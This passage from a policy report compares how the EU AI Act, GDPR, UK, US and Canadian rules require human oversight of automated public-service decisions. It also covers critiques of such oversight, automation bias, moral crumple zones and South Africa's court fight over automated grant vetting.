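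The rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, is stricter. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the clearest demand for redundancy in any of these laws, but under the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the main public uses of the technology. The two people can also work for the same organisation, and one can be the operator who ran the search. If both look at the same blurred image, they may well make the same mistake.

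Under Article 15, a provider may use technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, to make a system robust, but doesn't have to. This option concerns the system itself. The article doesn't require an agency to keep enough trained staff to take over when the AI fails.

Article 26 sets out the agency's own duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if the agency has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

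### A late start, and later still for existing systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply to AI for benefits decisions from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

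Systems already in use on those dates don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launched a benefits AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied. Faults tend to surface early, so the exemption could cover the period when claimants most need the rules. A significant design change would end the exemption sooner, but a change of data might not count as one, even if it were as large as HMRC's move from one year of travel records to five.

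The same amendments weakened a duty that already applied to organisations that use AI. These organisations had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it, but now they have to "take measures to support" that knowledge and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Another change should help to uncover discrimination by letting agencies, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias.

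### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception is likely to matter most to public bodies.

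The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule just by having someone click "accept". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

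The ruling could matter a great deal to public services. Polish job centre clerks accepted about 99% of the computer's results, so it would be hard to deny that they drew strongly on them. However, SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the court was partly concerned that the applicant could otherwise not get an explanation from either. It is less certain how the ruling applies when one agency both produces the score and makes the decision.

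A court would also need better evidence than an acceptance rate, because careful and careless reviewers can accept the same share of decisions.

### The UK, the US and Canada

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so they would cover many disability claims.

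A decision counts as solely automated under the Act if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act's safeguards apply only when human involvement is not meaningful, so an agency has a reason to describe its reviewers' work as meaningful even when they do very little. HMRC staff, for example, made each Child Benefit suspension by hand, but it would be hard to call their involvement meaningful.

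US federal agencies follow White House memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. People affected should be able to get a timely human review and to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

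The memorandum does not specify whether the overseer must be in the loop or on the loop. Rojas's plan to let agents at the Department of Agriculture work first and report back could therefore be lawful even for high-impact uses, if the department could show its monitoring was suitable. Agencies can also exempt small, short pilots from the minimum practices, so some systems may have fewer safeguards in their first months. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, and Utah's prescribing pilots depend on the state's own agreements.

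Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the lower two levels, a system can decide by itself. At the upper two, people must intervene at set points and make the final decision, and the department needs a contingency plan or backup system. This is the only one of these rules that clearly requires both more human involvement and a fallback as the stakes rise. Its main weakness is that departments rate their own systems by answering a questionnaire.

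| Rule | Does it require a person? | Does it require evidence that the person is effective? | Does it mention redundancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, to oversee high-risk systems, and usually two for remote biometric identification | Partly. Oversight must be effective, but there is no set test | Yes, as an option for providers |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions, with exceptions | No, but the person's role must be real | No |
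| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | On request, with tighter limits for sensitive data | No, but involvement must be "meaningful" to avoid the safeguards | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Partly. Agencies must train and assess operators | Yes, a fail-safe where practicable |
| Canadian directive | Yes, at the upper two levels | No | Yes, at the upper two levels |

None of these rules asks an agency to measure its reviewers' catch rate or false override rate.

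The laws and policies also differ in which software they cover. The GDPR, the UK Act and the Canadian directive apply to automated decisions whether the software learns from data or follows fixed rules. The AI Act and the US memorandum generally leave out software that only follows rules written by people, so they would probably not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt. The boundary is unclear, because the EU's 2026 amendments include some rule-based "expert systems" in a list of AI types for assessors.

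### Green's case against requiring human oversight

A law that requires a person to review an algorithm's decisions could do harm if the person can't do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that this usually happens. Twenty of the policies restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. The others emphasised the official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm, or went further and required the official's input to be meaningful.

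Green first objects that people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask of them. Most of the research Green reviewed found that people defer to bad advice or override good advice. The policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and the research they did cite on how people use algorithms usually raised doubts about it.

The second objection follows from the first. If officials and the public believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, they are more willing to accept a system that shouldn't be used at all because it is too inaccurate or unsuited to the task. The reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable without making it safer. The agency and its supplier can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

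Green proposes requiring agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Agencies could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. They would also need evidence that their form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. They would then have to publish the justification and get public review and approval before using the algorithm.

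Child welfare staff did well in Allegheny County and in the Colorado trial, so the first objection now looks too sweeping. But Green's proposal depends only on people's success being uncertain enough that an agency should have to demonstrate it, and the field evidence easily supports that.

The demand for evidence before launch is harder to meet. An agency can run the AI without acting on its output and test its reviewers with known errors, but it can't know how they will behave after a year of a real caseload. A single approval at the start would therefore come too early, and it would make more sense for approval to expire after a fixed period or whenever the model or its data changed substantially.

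Public approval may also be a weak protection for claimants, because a system promoted as a way to catch benefit cheats can be popular with people who never expect to claim. Green's fundamental rights test would help, but only if someone independent applied it. Cabinet did approve Robodebt, but the proposal its members received did not mention income averaging. Publishing that proposal would have given welfare lawyers a chance to ask how the department calculated the debts.

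### Reasons to keep a person anyway

In a legal article on the AI Act, also titled *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give two reasons for having a human overseer besides catching errors. One is accountability, because a person can be held liable and an AI can't. The other is empathy, as in their example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and offers more time instead of applying the usual standard.

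These replies to Green are reasonable, but they support different jobs from the one most reviewers have. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on a file won't learn about a claimant's siblings. If the aim is empathy, phoning the claimant before a refusal would do more than a second look at the score.

Corrêa and colleagues also conclude that the AI Act only partly delivers what it promises. It contains little on how an organisation should supervise its overseers and nothing on how long human oversight should last. It therefore does not specify when an agency can move from full review to sampling.

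### Can a law reduce automation bias?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt the requirement will achieve much as written, partly because a provider could treat it as a duty only to display a warning. They argue that courts and regulators should read it as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

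The duty also falls on only one of the two responsible organisations, the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The agency controls the workload, the training and what happens to staff who disagree with the AI. The Polish clerks' lack of time and fear of their supervisors would have been for the agency to fix. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring agencies to assign competent overseers and support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

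Article 14 mentions only the tendency to trust AI too much. A cautious provider could therefore design its system to cast doubt on its own answers, which would encourage reviewers to overrule correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this, since human mistakes at least leave people in charge. But a claimant who loses a correct award is still harmed.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision does not prove bias, because careful people also make mistakes. For many decisions, nobody can establish the right answer. A regulator would need records of many decisions, or the results of test cases with known errors.

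Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both the provider and the agency accountable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the system has a stop button and that staff attended a course, but it would give the same result for a team that catches 90% of errors and one that catches 10%. The cost of an experiment seems easy to justify for a system that affects thousands of benefit claims.

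### The moral crumple zone

When a bad decision gets through, the name on the file is usually the reviewer's. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of this in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

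Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In the Air France crash, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had control. They made serious mistakes in a situation that automation had helped create.

In a more recent case, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators had also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their inattention. The driver was clearly at fault, but so was Uber, because it relied on one person to stay alert for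 hours while almost nothing happened.

Elish's argument complicates the case for accountability that Corrêa and colleagues describe. Naming a responsible person is useful if that person can change the outcome. Otherwise it gives the public someone to blame without fixing the cause. Even good reviewers miss some errors, so disciplining whoever missed one would mostly punish reviewers for bad luck. It would also teach the others to overrule the AI whenever they felt nervous.

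A fairer rule would hold reviewers responsible for errors they had the time, information and authority to catch, and managers for everything else. Article 26 could support this once it applies, because an agency that gave its overseers no training or authority would itself be in breach. But each EU country decides how far its public bodies can be fined under the Act, so the penalty could be small or nothing.

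Blame does not always fall on junior staff. The Robodebt inquiry focused on ministers and senior officials, although taxpayers paid for the settlements.

### South Africa's automated vetting in court

South Africa offers a current test of how courts will treat a benefits system with almost no human check. In 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with little or no income, which now pays R370 a month (about US$23). It vets applicants by data matching, not machine learning.

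The Twala (2025) judgment, from the High Court in Pretoria, describes how the social security agency, SASSA, screens grant applicants. SASSA checks each applicant against government records on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population registration. It also runs a fully automated check with the applicant's bank. If more than R624 went into the account that month, SASSA refuses the grant, even if the money was a one-off gift or belonged to a relative who shares the account. If the two checks disagree, SASSA follows the bank check.

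Applicants could appeal, but only online and without any new evidence. An appeal therefore repeated the original assessment with the same information and could not correct any errors in that information. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that 99% of appeals failed, according to the campaigners who brought the case, #PayTheGrants and the think tank Institute for Economic Justice. One would expect a high failure rate when appeals can't consider anything new, so the figure doesn't show that the first decisions were nearly all correct.

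The campaigners also say that the databases wrongly exclude about a third of eligible people. The judgment cites a similar 2021 estimate that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. Researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old, and from how often people move in and out of work. Nobody had rechecked a sample of refusals, so the true rate could be quite different. Still, the government accepted in court that the databases were unreliable.

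The judgment's figures suggest that the number of grants fell suddenly in April 2022 because fewer people applied. Between March and April, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69%. Some accounts blame the automated checks for the fall. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, links it to the stricter digital process introduced that April. The new rules had made applications online-only and lowered the income limit. Either change could have put people off applying, and human review of decisions can't help people who never manage to apply.

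In January 2025, Judge Twala ruled that several of the grant's regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the database and bank checks. He called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person, to allow new evidence on appeal, and to count only regular earnings from work, business or investments as income.

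The government argued that it had to screen millions of people, that the risk of fraud was high, and that no other method could prove income as reliably. The judge accepted that large schemes need safeguards against abuse, but found that these served to keep eligible people out and save money. That finding about motive limits how far the ruling would apply elsewhere, since an agency that used the same data in good faith might have a stronger defence. The judge also thought it unreasonable to go on using records that the government knew to be wrong, and this point applies more widely.

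The court objected to inaccurate checks and to appeals that can't correct them, but it did not give applicants a right to have a person decide their claim. Gaffley likewise argues that automated decisions can be lawful but need monitoring. SASSA could perhaps satisfy the court with better data and a proper appeal, which would be closer to redundancy than to human review.

The government appealed, which normally suspends a ruling in South Africa. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The judges questioned whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That figure covers more than accurate vetting, because the order also requires the government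 to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028, and a permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules. The campaigners began the case in July 2023, so anyone wrongly refused that month has waited more than three years to find out whether the checks were lawful.
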